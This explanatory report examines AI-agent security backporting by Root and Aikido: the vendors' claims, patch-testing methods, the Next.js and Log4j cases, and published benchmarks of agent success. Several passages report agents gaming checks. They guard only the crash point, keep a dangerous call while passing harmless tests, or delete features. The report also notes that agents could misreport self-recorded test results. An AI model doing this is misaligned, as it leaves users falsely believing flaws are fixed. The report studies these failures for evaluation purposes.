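Whether people can review every patch also depends on how many there are. Amaral cites more than 20 new backports a day, along with "hundreds" of CVE fixes, a total that probably includes reused patches. If a careful reading takes half an hour, 20 backports would take ten hours of staff time a day, which a company of about 25 people could manage, but 200 would take 100 hours. Delbare promised "hundreds of verified patches a day" in a statement about the purchase, so a buyer should ask how many of those are new and whether a person reads each new diff in full.

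SiliconANGLE also reported that Root "makes no code changes at all" for over 80% of its fixes. Amaral's wording makes clear that the agents still write code for these fixes, but staff do not alter it. Staff do alter the agents' code in the remaining fixes, fewer than one in five.

### Who has to rebuild what

The fifth stage of Root's process is called "Rebuild and Deliver", yet SiliconANGLE described Root's fixes as requiring "no rebuild and no migration", and *Root*, Aikido's page about the 2025 partnership, promised "no rebuilds". *AVR Factory*, Root's older description of the system, lists rebuilding as a step and then criticises competitors for doing it.

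The word "rebuild" causes confusion because it describes jobs of very different sizes. Root criticizes suppliers that rebuild a whole container image from upstream source code, which can change many packages at once. Root rebuilds only the packages it repairs and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

An image consists of layers of files, and a file in a higher layer hides any file with the same name and location in a lower one. Root adds a single layer with the repaired packages on top of the customer's image. Programs in the container then use the repaired GLib, even though the old copy is still in a lower layer. Root also describes this, more loosely, as modifying packages "within the existing image layers".

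Whether the customer has to rebuild anything depends on what it takes from Root:

| What the customer takes | What Root builds | What the customer builds |
|---|---|---|
| A repaired copy of its own finished image | Any newly patched packages and the extra layer | Nothing |
| A repaired base image | The patched packages and the base image | Its application image, on top of the new base |
| A patched package for its application | The package | The application or image that contains the package |
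| A patch from Patch Stream | A test build | The package, then the application |

The bakery would usually be in the second or third row. Its programmer would not have to rewrite any pages but would have to rebuild the site's image and run the usual tests, so "no rewriting" would be a fairer promise than "no rebuild". In all four cases, the team must also put the new version into service, because a container that is already running keeps its old files.

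### An example: CVE-2025-29927 in Next.js

Next.js is a JavaScript framework for building websites, developed mainly by the company Vercel. It lets programmers write "middleware", code that runs before the site produces a page. Some sites use middleware to check whether a visitor has logged in.

Middleware sometimes requests another page from the same site, which could start the middleware again and create an endless loop. To prevent this, Next.js marked its internal requests with a header, a labelled line of information sent with a web request, and skipped the middleware for any request with that header. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) explains that the server did not check where the header came from, so an outsider could add it to an ordinary request and skip the login check. Sites that checked the login again later, or that Vercel hosted, were safe.

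In the maintainers' first fix, Next.js creates a secret random identifier when it starts, attaches it to its internal requests, and ignores the mark on any request without the identifier. The Next.js developer ijjk (2025), in *[backport] Update middleware request header*, did this for version 14 by adding 34 lines across four files, including 13 lines for a test, and removing none.

Those lines would not work unchanged in version 12, where the maintainers had to put some of the same logic in different places. The code that Next.js (2025) later deleted from version 12 reveals how they had done it:

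| Part of the fix | Version 14 | Version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Create the identifier | In the code that starts the router | In the code that starts the main server |
| Attach it to internal requests | In the file that prepares the middleware's surroundings | In the corresponding file, in a different folder |
| Reject a false mark | Remove the header in a filter for incoming requests | Check the identifier just before running the middleware |
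| Test the fix | Send a request with a newer testing function | Send the same request with an older function |

The third row is the difficult one because an agent working from the version 14 fix would have to find the code in version 12 that determines whether to skip the middleware, and add the check there. Copying the filter could leave the flaw open if nothing in version 12 called it. The other changes are more like the renamed functions and missing helpers in the date-reader example.

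For this flaw, though, the Next.js maintainers had already adapted the fix to version 12. They released 12.3.5 on 23 March 2025, less than two days after publishing the CVE. The release notes, Next.js' *v12.3.5* (2025), list only one change to the core code, the security backport. A team on 12.3.4 could install 12.3.5 with little risk of a breaking change, and an agent could copy the maintainers' fix straight into 12.3.4.

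Root nevertheless lists patched builds of 12.3.4. Root (2026) published its record of them on 4 June 2026, more than 14 months after upstream's release, although Root may have made the patch earlier. 12.3.5 looks like the kind of security-only release that Root's own rules accept in place of a backport. A customer whose settings allow only 12.3.4 would still have to use the patched build or change one number in those settings. For most teams, the backport adds very little to what upstream had already provided for free.

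The official fix also had a flaw. The server attached the secret identifier to every request the middleware made, including requests to other companies' servers. Whoever ran one of those servers could see the identifier and might have used it to get past the login check again. This flaw became CVE-2025-30218, and Debian's *CVE-2025-30218* lists 12.3.6 as the repaired release for version 12. Vercel had already planned to remove the whole loop-prevention mechanism, and the discovery sped this up. The maintainers deleted the mechanism from version 12 on 24 March, one day after releasing 12.3.5.

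A faithful backport of the first fix would have copied this mistake. Root does instruct its agents not to assume that upstream's fix is safe, and to check whether the imported code creates new vulnerabilities. In its record, Root lists two builds, 12.3.4-root.io.1 and 12.3.4-root.io.2, as well as 12.3.4-aikido.2, but does not explain what changed between them. A customer should ask whether the current build keeps the secret identifier or removes the mechanism, as 12.3.6 does.

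Upstream maintainers may not review a backport carefully either. The version 13 backport, *[backport] middleware subrequest patch* (2025), was merged within about two minutes of ijjk marking it ready for review, when only 32 of 55 automated checks had passed. The failures ijjk listed came from a tool for creating new projects and were probably unrelated to the fix, but a supplier that accepted AI-written patches this way would attract criticism.

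The history of the flaw supports Root's broader argument about old versions. Researchers first reported it in version 12 on 27 February 2025, and Vercel gave the report low priority because the version was old. Vercel was about to end security support for version 12 and had not planned to patch it. It made an exception for version 13 after feedback from users, and released the version 12 fix the next morning. Users of an unsupported release cannot count on Vercel making such an exception again.

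Backports become more useful when upstream stops making exceptions to fix old versions. HeroDevs, a company that sells continued support for old open-source software, based its own version 12 series on upstream's 12.3.7. Its *NES for Next.js 12.3.x* includes a fix for CVE-2025-32421, a later flaw that could make a site serve the wrong stored data. The company was still releasing fixes in August 2026, according to its *Next.js 12.3.x Release Notes*. A team that must stay on version 12 should judge Root by how it handles these newer flaws, since upstream has already fixed CVE-2025-29927.

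### What Root does not publish

Root does not publicly name the AI models behind its agents. Its *Trust Center* lists two outside service providers, Amazon Web Services for computing and SendGrid for email, but no AI company. Root could be running models on Amazon's computers, or it may leave AI companies off because repairing public code does not require customers' data. The list may also be incomplete, since Root tells readers to ask for the fullest version. A change of model could alter the quality of the patches, so a buyer should ask whether Root repeats its tests when it changes models.

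Root also does not give exact rules for when an agent turns down a job. The descriptions mention a feasibility check and scores for complexity, security and confidence, but not the values that stop a patch or send it to a person. Customers therefore cannot predict whether a difficult package will get a patch. The best substitute is to give Root a list of their oldest and most awkward packages before signing and see which ones it can repair.

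Root publicly shows basic facts about a CVE, the affected packages and whether it has a fix, but only logged-in users can see the patch's diff and the agents' steps. Someone considering the product could ask for the diff of 12.3.4-aikido.2 and compare it with upstream's 12.3.5 and 12.3.6. Because the maintainers' work is public, an experienced JavaScript programmer could probably make the comparison in an hour or two.

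## Checking that a patch closes the flaw and breaks nothing

A security patch has to stop the attack and leave everything else working. Either is easy to achieve alone. If date-reader refused every date, the very long ones could no longer freeze the bakery's server, but nobody could order a cake. Leaving date-reader unchanged would keep orders working, but an attacker could still freeze the server.

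The bakery would notice a broken order form within the hour, but it might never find out that a patch failed to close the flaw, because the scanner stops reporting the CVE when it detects the new version number. In Root's workshop, Amaral warns that such a patch "can be worse than no patch".

### Running the exploit before and after

The tester sets up a small application with the unpatched package and attacks it with a proof-of-concept exploit. For date-reader, the exploit could be an order form submitted with a million-character date, which should freeze the server. The tester then swaps in the patched build, changes nothing else and repeats the attack. *This Shit is Hard*, by Root's competitor Chainguard, describes this procedure for Python packages.

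Testers need to run the exploit on the unpatched package as well, because it can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as a setting that turns the vulnerable feature off, and a useless patch could then appear to work. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes an AI system that finds and repairs flaws. As a further check, the system removes the patch and confirms that the exploit works again.

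Suppliers often have to write the exploit themselves. Chainguard finds that CVE reports rarely include steps to reproduce the flaw, so it uses AI agents to write exploits and has found them good at it. Gordon mentions only "known exploits" when describing Root's process, but Root's *Backport Conformance* also allows "synthetic" ones. An agent that misunderstands the flaw may write an exploit for a different problem and then a patch that stops it. Running the exploit on the old package shows that the problem exists but doesn't confirm that it is the one in the CVE.

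Even a correct exploit tests only one route to the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a program into instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. If a function call has 15 or more arguments (the values passed to the function), the compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler's code, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated one of them as a list and read memory it should not have.

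The developers corrected the compiler, while an AI agent added a check to the virtual machine at the point where it crashed. The check stopped the original exploit, but other routines in the virtual machine read arguments the same way without it, so a similar command still triggered the flaw. Some inputs could also get past the check, and the program then silently used the wrong arguments.

Agents often make the mistake of guarding only the place where a crash appears. Shen and colleagues examined 81 patches by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that stopped the original exploit but failed fuller checks. Codex had made this mistake in 41 of them.

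A supplier can look for other routes to a flaw by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of automatically altered inputs. Shen and colleagues ran a fuzzer for ten minutes on inputs that followed the original exploit's path and found a median of 33 new exploits per flaw, while ordinary fuzzing found four in the same time. Most finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for automated security systems, tested their patches against extra exploits before submitting them, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

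Fuzzing works best on C and C++ programs, where a memory fault usually causes a crash that a tool can detect. The Next.js flaw let a visitor skip the login check without causing a crash. Someone has to define what counts as a successful attack before testing for variants of a flaw like that.

### Comparing test results with the unpatched baseline

Most established packages come with their own tests. The tester runs them on the unpatched package, records which ones pass, fail or do not run, and runs them again after the patch. Old packages often fail some tests even before the patch, so only new failures count against it.

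In Root's workshop, the agent makes its two-word change to Airflow, then runs one file of Airflow's tests. 58 tests pass, and the one that fails also failed before the patch. This is decent evidence that the change did not damage the code that hides passwords. But unless one of the 58 tests checks that Airflow hides proxy logins, the results are not evidence that it now does.

Getting an old package's tests to run can take longer than writing the patch. Chainguard has to work out which versions of dozens or even hundreds of dependencies worked together when the package came out. It reports that a clean run takes hours for both people and AI agents. It also says it will not backport a fix to a package with too few tests. Gordon says Root's whole process takes 30 to 45 minutes for a new fix. Root may be faster because it prepares its test environments in advance or because it runs only some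 of the tests, as it does in the workshop, so a buyer should ask which it does.

Passing tests are weak evidence of security if the tests contain no attacks. In an example from *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), an agent had to fix a program that let attackers insert operating system commands and have them run. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the call that ran the commands. The tests all passed because they used only harmless input.

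Tests can also miss a patch that destroys a feature. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DeepDiff*, describe a flaw in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. OpenSC converted a name into a number and used the number as a position in a table, without checking that the table was long enough. The developers added the missing check. The researchers then made a faulty version of that patch, which stops the exploit and passes the project's tests:

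| Input | Vulnerable program | Developers' patch | Faulty patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious name | Crashes | Rejects the name | Rejects the name |
| Valid name | Creates a file | Creates a file | Rejects the name |

The researchers created this fault deliberately, but AI agents introduce similar ones unprompted. One system Shen and colleagues tested, Buttercup, had to repair a flaw in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic. It removed the flaw by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

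Sarker and Lahiri propose running the vulnerable and patched programs side by side on harmless inputs. The two should behave identically, so the old program's output can serve as the correct answer and nobody has to write new tests. They tried this on 251 faulty patches that all stopped the original crash. Running the patched programs and watching for new crashes or build failures exposed 6% of the faults, while comparing the programs' behaviour exposed 64%.

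The comparison exposed only 10% of the faults when the researchers made inputs by mechanically altering the original exploit, but 64% when AI agents studied each patch and designed inputs for it. The method also flagged 18% of the correct patches, because developers sometimes deliberately change how a program treats harmless input, and a person still has to sort out those cases.

Socket, another supplier, includes comparison with the original package in the checks listed on its *Certified Patches* product page. Root's published list doesn't include this comparison, but it does include tests of how other packages work with the patched one.

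### Scanning and reading the changed code

A scan of the changed code looks for dangerous constructions, such as passing a visitor's text to the operating system as a command. It is mainly useful for catching patches that introduce new flaws. If the scan covers only new lines, it will miss the operating-system example above, because the dangerous call was already there. It would probably miss the OpenSC fault too, since a reversed condition does not look dangerous.

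A person reading the patch is more likely to notice that the condition is backwards. At Chainguard, the engineer in charge of the backport and a second engineer who knows Python packages well both review the patch, the test results, and the notes on how the agent adapted the fix.

Comparing a backport with upstream's fix is awkward because the line numbers and surrounding code differ. Chainguard built a "diff of diffs" tool that hides those differences and shows only where the backport departs from the original fix, which makes it easy to spot a line missing from the backport.

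The tool cannot show a reviewer code that neither patch changes, such as date-reader 1.4's second function for reading dates. To find it, the reviewer has to search the rest of the old package for code that does the same job, which takes longer than reading a ten-line change.

### Log4Shell: an official fix that missed a route

Log4j is a Java package that applications use to write logs. In December 2021, a flaw in it called Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) became public. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written piece of text. Log4j treated part of the text as an instruction to look something up on another computer, and could then run code from there.

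The maintainers released a fix in version 2.15.0. Among other changes, it restricted these lookups to the server itself, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks. But some applications used non-default Log4j settings that added stored details about the current request, such as a user name, to each log entry. An attacker who controlled one of those details could still trigger a lookup.

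This gap got its own identifier, CVE-2021-45046. Its severity score was initially 3.7 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Second Log4j Vulnerability* (2021). The score later rose to 9.0 in the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*, which lists the gap as a flaw that lets attackers run code.

An exploit that put the malicious text in an ordinary log message would have worked on the old version and failed on 2.15.0, so the fix would have passed a before-and-after test. Comparing the patch with upstream's would not have revealed the problem either, because upstream had made the mistake. Chainguard backports only patches that upstream has accepted, which keeps out code from strangers but would not have kept out the 2.15.0 fix. A supplier therefore has to keep tracking a flaw after shipping a patch, and retest old patches when somebody publishes a new exploit.

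The maintainers closed the gap in 2.16.0, which needed Java 8 or later. They soon released a free backport, 2.12.2, for applications still on Java 7. It was not ready when SANS wrote its advice, but teams on Java 7 could delete the lookup code from the package by hand.

Some applications also had a second copy of the flaw, so a team could update Log4j itself and still have the vulnerable code. GitHub's *GHSA-7rjr-3q55-vv33* (2021), an advisory about the gap, lists a separate package, pax-logging-log4j2, which includes Log4j's code and needed its own release.

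### Root's three validators and its final reviewer

Root puts every patch through three automatic checks, which it calls validators and runs at the same time. Gordon says a patch must pass all three.

| Validator | What Root requires | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Security Analysis | The patch scores above a threshold in a search for dangerous patterns | A condition written the wrong way round |
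| Proof-of-Concept Verification | Known exploits work on the unpatched version and fail on the patched one | Another route to the flaw, as in Log4j 2.15.0 |
| Functional Testing | The package's test results are no worse than before | A change in behaviour that no test covers |

*Backport Conformance* describes approval differently, as a "holistic determination" with "no single pass/fail metric". Both descriptions can be true if the validators set a minimum standard and a reviewer then weighs the rest of the evidence. Approval would then depend heavily on how good the reviewer is.

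Root's final reviewer is the Security Analyst agent, but Amaral describes agents with the same name assessing flaws before any patch exists, and Root's documentation describes the research report as the Security Analyst's findings. Root may use separate copies with different instructions. If the same agent does both jobs, though, an error in its initial assessment of a flaw could also lead it to approve a patch based on that error.

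If the Security Analyst calls in a person, that person receives a summary of every decision, score and test result. Gordon presents this as an advantage because nobody has to rerun the tests or search through diffs. That saves time, but the person may see only the evidence that the agents collected. Amaral's claim that people review every patch would be more reassuring if Root said how often they reject one.

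AI reviewers can share blind spots with the agents they review, especially if both use the same model, and they may also accept a patch that only appears to work. Team Atlanta's system, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, used an AI judge to decide whether a patch addressed the root cause. Shen and colleagues report that some of its patches passed the automatic checks but were still wrong. Agents can also satisfy a test without solving the problem behind it. In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed code outside the chain of functions running when the program crashed. In 64% of those tasks, Codex changed code inside that chain and still stopped the supplied exploit. Neither finding comes from Root's system. Having ordinary software run the tests and record the results is a good safeguard, because agents then can't misreport them. Chainguard uses ordinary software to check much of its agents' work.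 In *The History Is the Detector*, all 23 patches passed the exploit test, but the agent recorded the results itself and the researchers did not rerun the tests, so a misreported result could have gone unnoticed.

### How many faulty patches get through

Suppose a supplier produces 300 patches a day, 5% of them are faulty, and its checks catch 90% of the faults. That makes 15 faulty patches a day, of which the checks stop 13.5 and customers receive 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, since Root does not publish its fault rate. The table changes one assumption at a time:

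| Assumption | Faulty patches written per day | Faulty patches shipped per day | Shipped per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 | 1.5 | 548 |
| 100 patches a day | 5 | 0.5 | 183 |
| 2% faulty | 6 | 0.6 | 219 |
| 20% faulty | 60 | 6 | 2,190 |
| Checks catch 64% | 15 | 5.4 | 1,971 |
| Checks catch 99% | 15 | 0.15 | 55 |

The number of faulty patches shipped is proportional to the share of faults that the checks miss, so raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% cuts that number by a factor of ten. The 5% figure is probably too low for difficult flaws, since the best agent in Shen and colleagues' deliberately hard benchmark failed 41% of the tasks.

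The 90% may also be too high. Two checks that each catch 70% of faults would together catch 91% if they missed faults independently, and customers would receive about 1.4 faulty patches a day. If both missed the same faults, the second check would add nothing and customers would receive 4.5 a day. Shen and colleagues found by manual review that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed all their extensive checks left part of the underlying flaw unfixed.

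Stricter checks take more staff time. If a comparison of behaviour flagged 18% of the 285 correct patches, staff would have to examine about 51 of them a day. At half an hour each, that would take about 26 hours.

Reusing patches makes faults arrive in clusters. Root produces about 20 new backports a day. If 5% were faulty and checks caught 90% of those, Root would release one faulty patch every ten days. If it delivered each patch 15 times, customers would still receive an average of 1.5 faulty copies a day, but one customer's report could lead to a correction for everyone else with the same patch, provided Root keeps track of who has it.

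A single customer faces a moderate risk. In the starting case, about one in 190 shipped patches is faulty. The ordering service in the earlier example needed backports for 46 flaws. If each flaw had a separate patch, the service would have roughly a 21% chance of receiving at least one faulty patch. If the fault left a flaw open, the service would be no easier to attack than before, but its team would wrongly believe it was safe. If the fault broke a feature, the team's own tests might catch it before customers noticed.

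In August 2025, Amaral claimed a "99.9% success rate" over thousands of patch deployments but did not define success. If he meant that the patch installed and the application kept running, an incomplete fix would count as a success. By his account, Root's engineers were still developing the patches at the time, so the figure may not apply to the agents' work.

### A short acceptance checklist

A buyer can test a supplier by choosing about five patches, including at least one for an old and awkward package. Root should be able to supply most of the evidence, because it includes test results in its build records and offers customers the diff and research report. For each patch, the buyer should ask for:

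- The original output of the exploit test on the unpatched and patched versions, and whether the exploit was public or the supplier wrote it.
- The result of at least one attack that reaches the flaw by a different route.
- The numbers of tests that passed, failed and did not run, before and after the patch, and whether any of them run the changed lines.
- The diff beside upstream's fix, with an explanation of each difference and of any later correction upstream made.
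- Confirmation that a person read the whole diff, and what that person checked beyond it.
- A promise to notify customers and replace the patch if somebody finds a fault in it.

The buyer should then install the patched builds in a test copy of its own application, run its usual tests, and practise going back to the old version.

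## How often AI-written backports succeed

Root and Aikido have published figures on the speed and volume of their patches, but much less on how many of the patches are correct. Academic researchers have tested similar AI agents and found success rates for backports from 24% to 91%, depending mainly on the programming language and on how much the old code differs from the new. Most of those tests used models that are more than a year old.

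### The companies' figures

Most of the companies' figures appeared in coverage of the purchase. The 180-second average comes from a summary of a Root sales document on EM360Tech, a business technology site. The 95% figure comes from an interview with Riopel that Insight Partners published a week after the deal.

| Figure | Source | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 minutes per patch | SiliconANGLE | Time to research, write, test and ship a patch | Time in the queue, and attempts that failed |
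| 180 seconds on average | Root, on EM360Tech | Repairs to more than 2,000 container images | The date, the method and the share of new patches |
| Hundreds of verified patches a day | Delbare | Patches generated | How many are new |
| More than 95% resolved automatically | Riopel, to Insight Partners | Vulnerabilities | The total, and what "resolved" means |
| More than 1,000 vulnerabilities cleared in two weeks | Root, on its customer BigID | Vulnerabilities in six images | How many an ordinary update would have cleared |

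The two times conflict less than they seem to. If a new patch takes at least 15 minutes, a three-minute average requires that no more than a fifth of repairs need a new patch and that the rest take almost no time. That is plausible for container images, because Root installs the Linux distribution's own update or reuses a stored patch whenever it can. The three-minute average is therefore weak evidence of how long a new backport takes for a JavaScript package. Neither figure measures how long a customer waits, which can be days if the package has to join the queue, according to Root's documentation.

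Reused patches also make the 95% hard to interpret. Suppose Root delivers 300 patches a day and 20 of them are new backports, roughly the number Amaral gave. If all 280 reused patches count as resolved automatically, Root would reach 95% even if its agents completed only five of the 20 new ones. The true rate for new backports may be far higher, but nobody can work it out from this figure. A patch resolved "automatically" may also still need a person's approval. Riopel said Root wants a person to have "a quick look" before a patch reaches a large company or a government body, and that human involvement is "slowly reducing".

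The claim of "100% CVE elimination", also from the EM360Tech summary, contradicts Root's own list of statuses, which includes "No Fix Available". According to the same summary, developers get back 15 to 25 hours a week. That is 38% to 63% of a 40-hour week, which is believable for someone whose main job is patching but not for a typical programmer.

BigID is at least a named customer, but some of the vulnerabilities it cleared may have needed only ordinary Debian or Ubuntu updates. Its six images had an average of about 170 vulnerabilities each. Scanners normally report a flaw once for each image that contains it, so repairing one Debian package in all six images could remove six entries per CVE. To judge what Root added, a buyer would need to know how many vulnerabilities remained after an ordinary system update, how many different patches Root wrote, and whether any of them broke something.

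### What "no code changes" means

The claim that Root makes "no code changes at all" in more than four out of five cases almost certainly refers to edits by Root's own staff, as Amaral's account indicated, and not to changes in the customer's application. Two reports of the purchase support this reading. SiliconANGLE describes the reviewer as "signing off rather than writing the patch", and Open Source For You says over 80% of cases needed no "manual code changes".

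This rate measures approval rather than success, since a reviewer who overlooks a fault also makes no edits. It is also less surprising given that most backports are simple. *BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) examined 619 backports that maintainers had written for Python, Java and JavaScript packages. In 48% of them, the fix and the surrounding code were the same as in the newer version, and in another 26% the maintainers only had to put the same lines in a different place.

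### Controlled tests of AI agents

There is less independent evidence on patching than on finding flaws. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews published results on both and concludes that repair is the least measured part of the work. Much of the evidence on whether agents can check patches comes from the companies that built the agents.

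Three academic studies test backporting directly. *PortGPT* (2025) describes a backporting agent that can search a project's history, look up functions and try to compile its patch. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests that agent and several other tools on newer and more varied cases. Both studies mostly use C and C++ programs such as the Linux kernel. Zhong and colleagues took their cases from npm, Maven and PyPI, Python's package system, so their results are the most relevant to Aikido Libraries.

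Two more studies asked agents to repair a flaw without showing them upstream's fix. Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vul4Py*, used Python packages, and Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, used Java and C or C++ programs. The table gives the best result in each test:

| Test | Tasks | Model | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PortGPT*, older Linux cases | 1,815 | GPT-4o | The patch matches the maintainers' or reviewers judge it correct | 89% |
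| *PortGPT*, harder cases | 146 | GPT-5 | The same | 63% |
| Yang and colleagues, newer cases | 634 | GPT-4o | The patch closely matches the developers' and reviewers accept any differences | 66% |
| Yang and colleagues, cases with a working exploit | 45 | GPT-4o | The patch stops the exploit and passes the developers' test | 80% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 202 | Claude Sonnet 4 | The patch passes the new security tests and the existing tests | 71% |
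| Bui and colleagues, no fix shown | 100 | Claude Sonnet 4 | The patch passes both kinds of test and reviewers confirm it | 41% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, no fix shown | 101 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | The patch blocks every withheld attack that the official fix blocks | 75% |

In each of the 202 tasks in BackportBench, maintainers had fixed the same flaw in a newer and an older version of a package. The agent received the code of both versions and the fix for the newer one, and had to repair the older one. BackportBench then ran the tests that came with the maintainers' backport. Some of these tests fail until the flaw is fixed, and the others check that existing features still work.

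The best agent overall solved 91% of the Python tasks but only 46% of the Java tasks and 43% of the JavaScript ones. There were just 23 JavaScript tasks, of which it solved ten and another model solved 13. The models struggled partly because they had trouble finding the code to change. When the researchers told them which files to edit, each of the three models tested solved 14 of the 23. The agent software was also originally built for Python, and other researchers later extended it to Java and JavaScript. The JavaScript score is still more relevant to the bakery's Bootstrap patch than the Python score.

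In 38 of the best agent's 59 failures, the patched package passed the existing tests but failed the security tests. Customers are unlikely to notice this kind of failure. The agent also failed 32 of the 104 tasks in which the maintainers had used the newer fix unchanged. Git can often copy such a fix automatically, so a supplier should try that and test the result before asking an agent to write one.

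The strongest field evidence in these studies comes from Linux. *PortGPT* identified 18 security fixes that had failed to transfer to the 6.1 series of the kernel and that nobody had adapted by hand. The agent produced correct patches for nine of them, and the kernel's maintainers reviewed and accepted all nine. On 16 similar jobs for Ubuntu, the agent succeeded in ten.

*PortGPT* took an average of 167 seconds and $0.19 in model fees per patch. An agent can therefore write and compile a small backport in three minutes, and Root's figure of 180 seconds could be accurate for that work. Running all of an old package's tests can take far longer.

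SiliconANGLE compared Root's 15 to 40 minutes with "weeks" for the same work by hand, but the maintainers in Zhong and colleagues' data didn't need weeks. At least three quarters of the unchanged backports came out on the same day as the original fix, and those that needed logical or structural changes came out ten days after it on average. These figures cover only the backports that somebody chose to write, and without Root, usually nobody writes one.

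### Why the scores differ

Success depends most on how much the fix has to be rewritten. Yang and colleagues sorted their cases by how much developers had changed each fix to backport it. *PortGPT*'s agent succeeded in 85% of the cases that needed no change, 74% of those where only the location differed, 49% of those with changed names or similar details, and 24% of those that needed different logic or structure. It succeeded on 74% of changes to a single file and 26% of changes to more than five files. No tool successfully backported a patch longer than 500 lines.

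In one failed backport, the original change to Linux passed a setting between functions inside a data structure. The developers of GrapheneOS, a phone operating system, wanted the same change in their older copy of Linux. That copy had no such structure, so the backport had to pass the setting explicitly through a chain of four functions. The agent made a mistake when editing a shared definitions file and left out all eight changes needed to pass the setting along the chain.

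Yang and colleagues also examined 120 failed attempts by different tools at hard cases. In 45%, the patch was malformed, in the wrong place or mixed with unrelated edits. In 39%, the tool made only some of the changes that had to be made together. Most of the rest involved functions that were missing from the old version or behaved differently there. When the researchers gave *PortGPT*'s agent the error messages and let it try again, its score on the 45 cases with exploits rose only from 36 to 37.

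Backporting a patch across a larger version gap tends to require more rewriting, and the benchmarks probably understate this difficulty. They contain only backports that maintainers thought worth writing, and most of those in BackportBench crossed at most one major version, while a company that pays for patched builds may be several major versions behind. JavaScript customers have the least evidence, because npm had 30% of the vulnerability records in Zhong and colleagues' data but less than 12% of the good backports.

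AI agents seem to do much better when they can see the upstream fix. With Claude Sonnet 4, the best agents solved 91% of Python tasks when they had a fix to adapt and 41% when they had to write their own, although in the second case they were told which lines the developers had changed. The flaws and the agent software also differed, so the fix does not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a good reason for Root to wait for an official fix, and for customers to be wary of any patch that Root writes without one.

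Scores also depend on who defines a correct patch. The developers of Mystique, an older tool, had reported a success rate of 92%. Yang and colleagues measured 15% under stricter rules that required every part of a patch to be right. A supplier could use either standard when it publishes a success rate.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Bui and colleagues tested patches against both the exploit and the project's ordinary tests, then read the ones that passed both. Across all the tools they tried, 119 patches stopped the exploit. Fifteen of these failed the ordinary tests, and reviewers found that another six missed conditions the developers' fix covers. Testing only against the exploit would have given 119 successes instead of 98, and 51 instead of 41 for the best agent.

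Iranmanesh and colleagues tested each patch by attacking it. One agent wrote an exploit, a second agent patched the program, and the first agent then looked for another way to use the same flaw. It found one in 41 of 101 runs, even though the patch had stopped the original exploit. That count may be slightly too high because the researchers did not check mechanically that each new attack was truly different. Each successful attack became a test that the next version of the patch had to pass.

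The researchers had also written their own attacks, which they kept from the agents until the end. When the agents had a single attempt and no exploit to work from, their patches for 65 of the 101 flaws blocked every attack that the official fix blocks. With the repeated attacks, patches for 76 flaws did. The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw, which is cheap for a supplier that can reuse the patch for many customers. Root has not published how many of its patches block new attacks.

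Official fixes can be incomplete too, as with Log4j. For 40 of the 101 flaws, the researchers found an attack that worked even against the official fix. One of these flaws was in plexus-utils, a Java package that unpacks archives (files that bundle other files). A malicious archive could write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's location began with the folder's location. But if the folder was called "target", a file bound for a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" also passed, because its location began with the same letters. The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later.

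Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study of 4,080 security fixes, in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely. It is therefore fairer to compare AI-written backports with the work of human developers than with perfection.

### The age of the models

The tests used GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), GPT-5 (summer 2025) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (autumn 2025). Companies have since released much stronger models, which Root may be using.

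Newer models have scored higher, but on different tests. Lbath and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% of the flaws in a benchmark of real CVEs. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that anyone can download and run, fixed 80%. Lbath and colleagues also report that developers later withdrew only 0.53% of the fixes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that writes and checks patches for selected partners. That figure excludes faulty patches that developers haven't noticed.

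A newer model does not always help with the hardest cases. *PortGPT* reports that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the number of successes from 91 to 92 out of 146 cases, but lowered it from 34 to 31 among the 78 cases that needed structural changes. The researchers had built the agent around GPT-4o, which may have limited GPT-5's performance. Current agents probably beat most of the scores in the table, especially for small patches in JavaScript and Java. It is much less certain how much better they are at moving a fix across several major versions.

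### The emergencies of autumn 2026

New flaws that need urgent repair are the best test of Root's speed, because Root has no stored patches for them. Several appeared in October and November 2026, including Node2Shell, Java4Shell and a group of flaws in PHP, a language many websites run on.

Node2Shell came from a flaw in Brotli, software that compresses web traffic. Aikido's *Node2Shell Brotli vuln (CVE-2026-111497) evolves to HTTP2Shell* warns that the flaw affects many libraries and applications that use Brotli, and tells readers to check their versions and upgrade to the fix. This is sensible advice for anyone who can upgrade. It is unclear whether Aikido supplied a patched build for those who could not, or how soon. This is also unclear for Java4Shell and the PHP flaws.

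For each emergency, a buyer can ask Aikido when the flaw became public, when upstream released its fix, and when customers could first download a patched build. The buyer should also ask which old versions Aikido covered on the first day, because a build for the most popular version within an hour doesn't help a company pinned to a different one. Public OSV records can help check the answers, but they may be dated later than the builds.

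### A public test of Root's claims

BackportBench's tasks and test environments are public, so Root could run its agents on them and compare the results with those of other agents, particularly on the 90 Java and JavaScript tasks. The comparison would not be conclusive, because the maintainers' answers are also public and Root's agents, which normally search for existing fixes, might find them.

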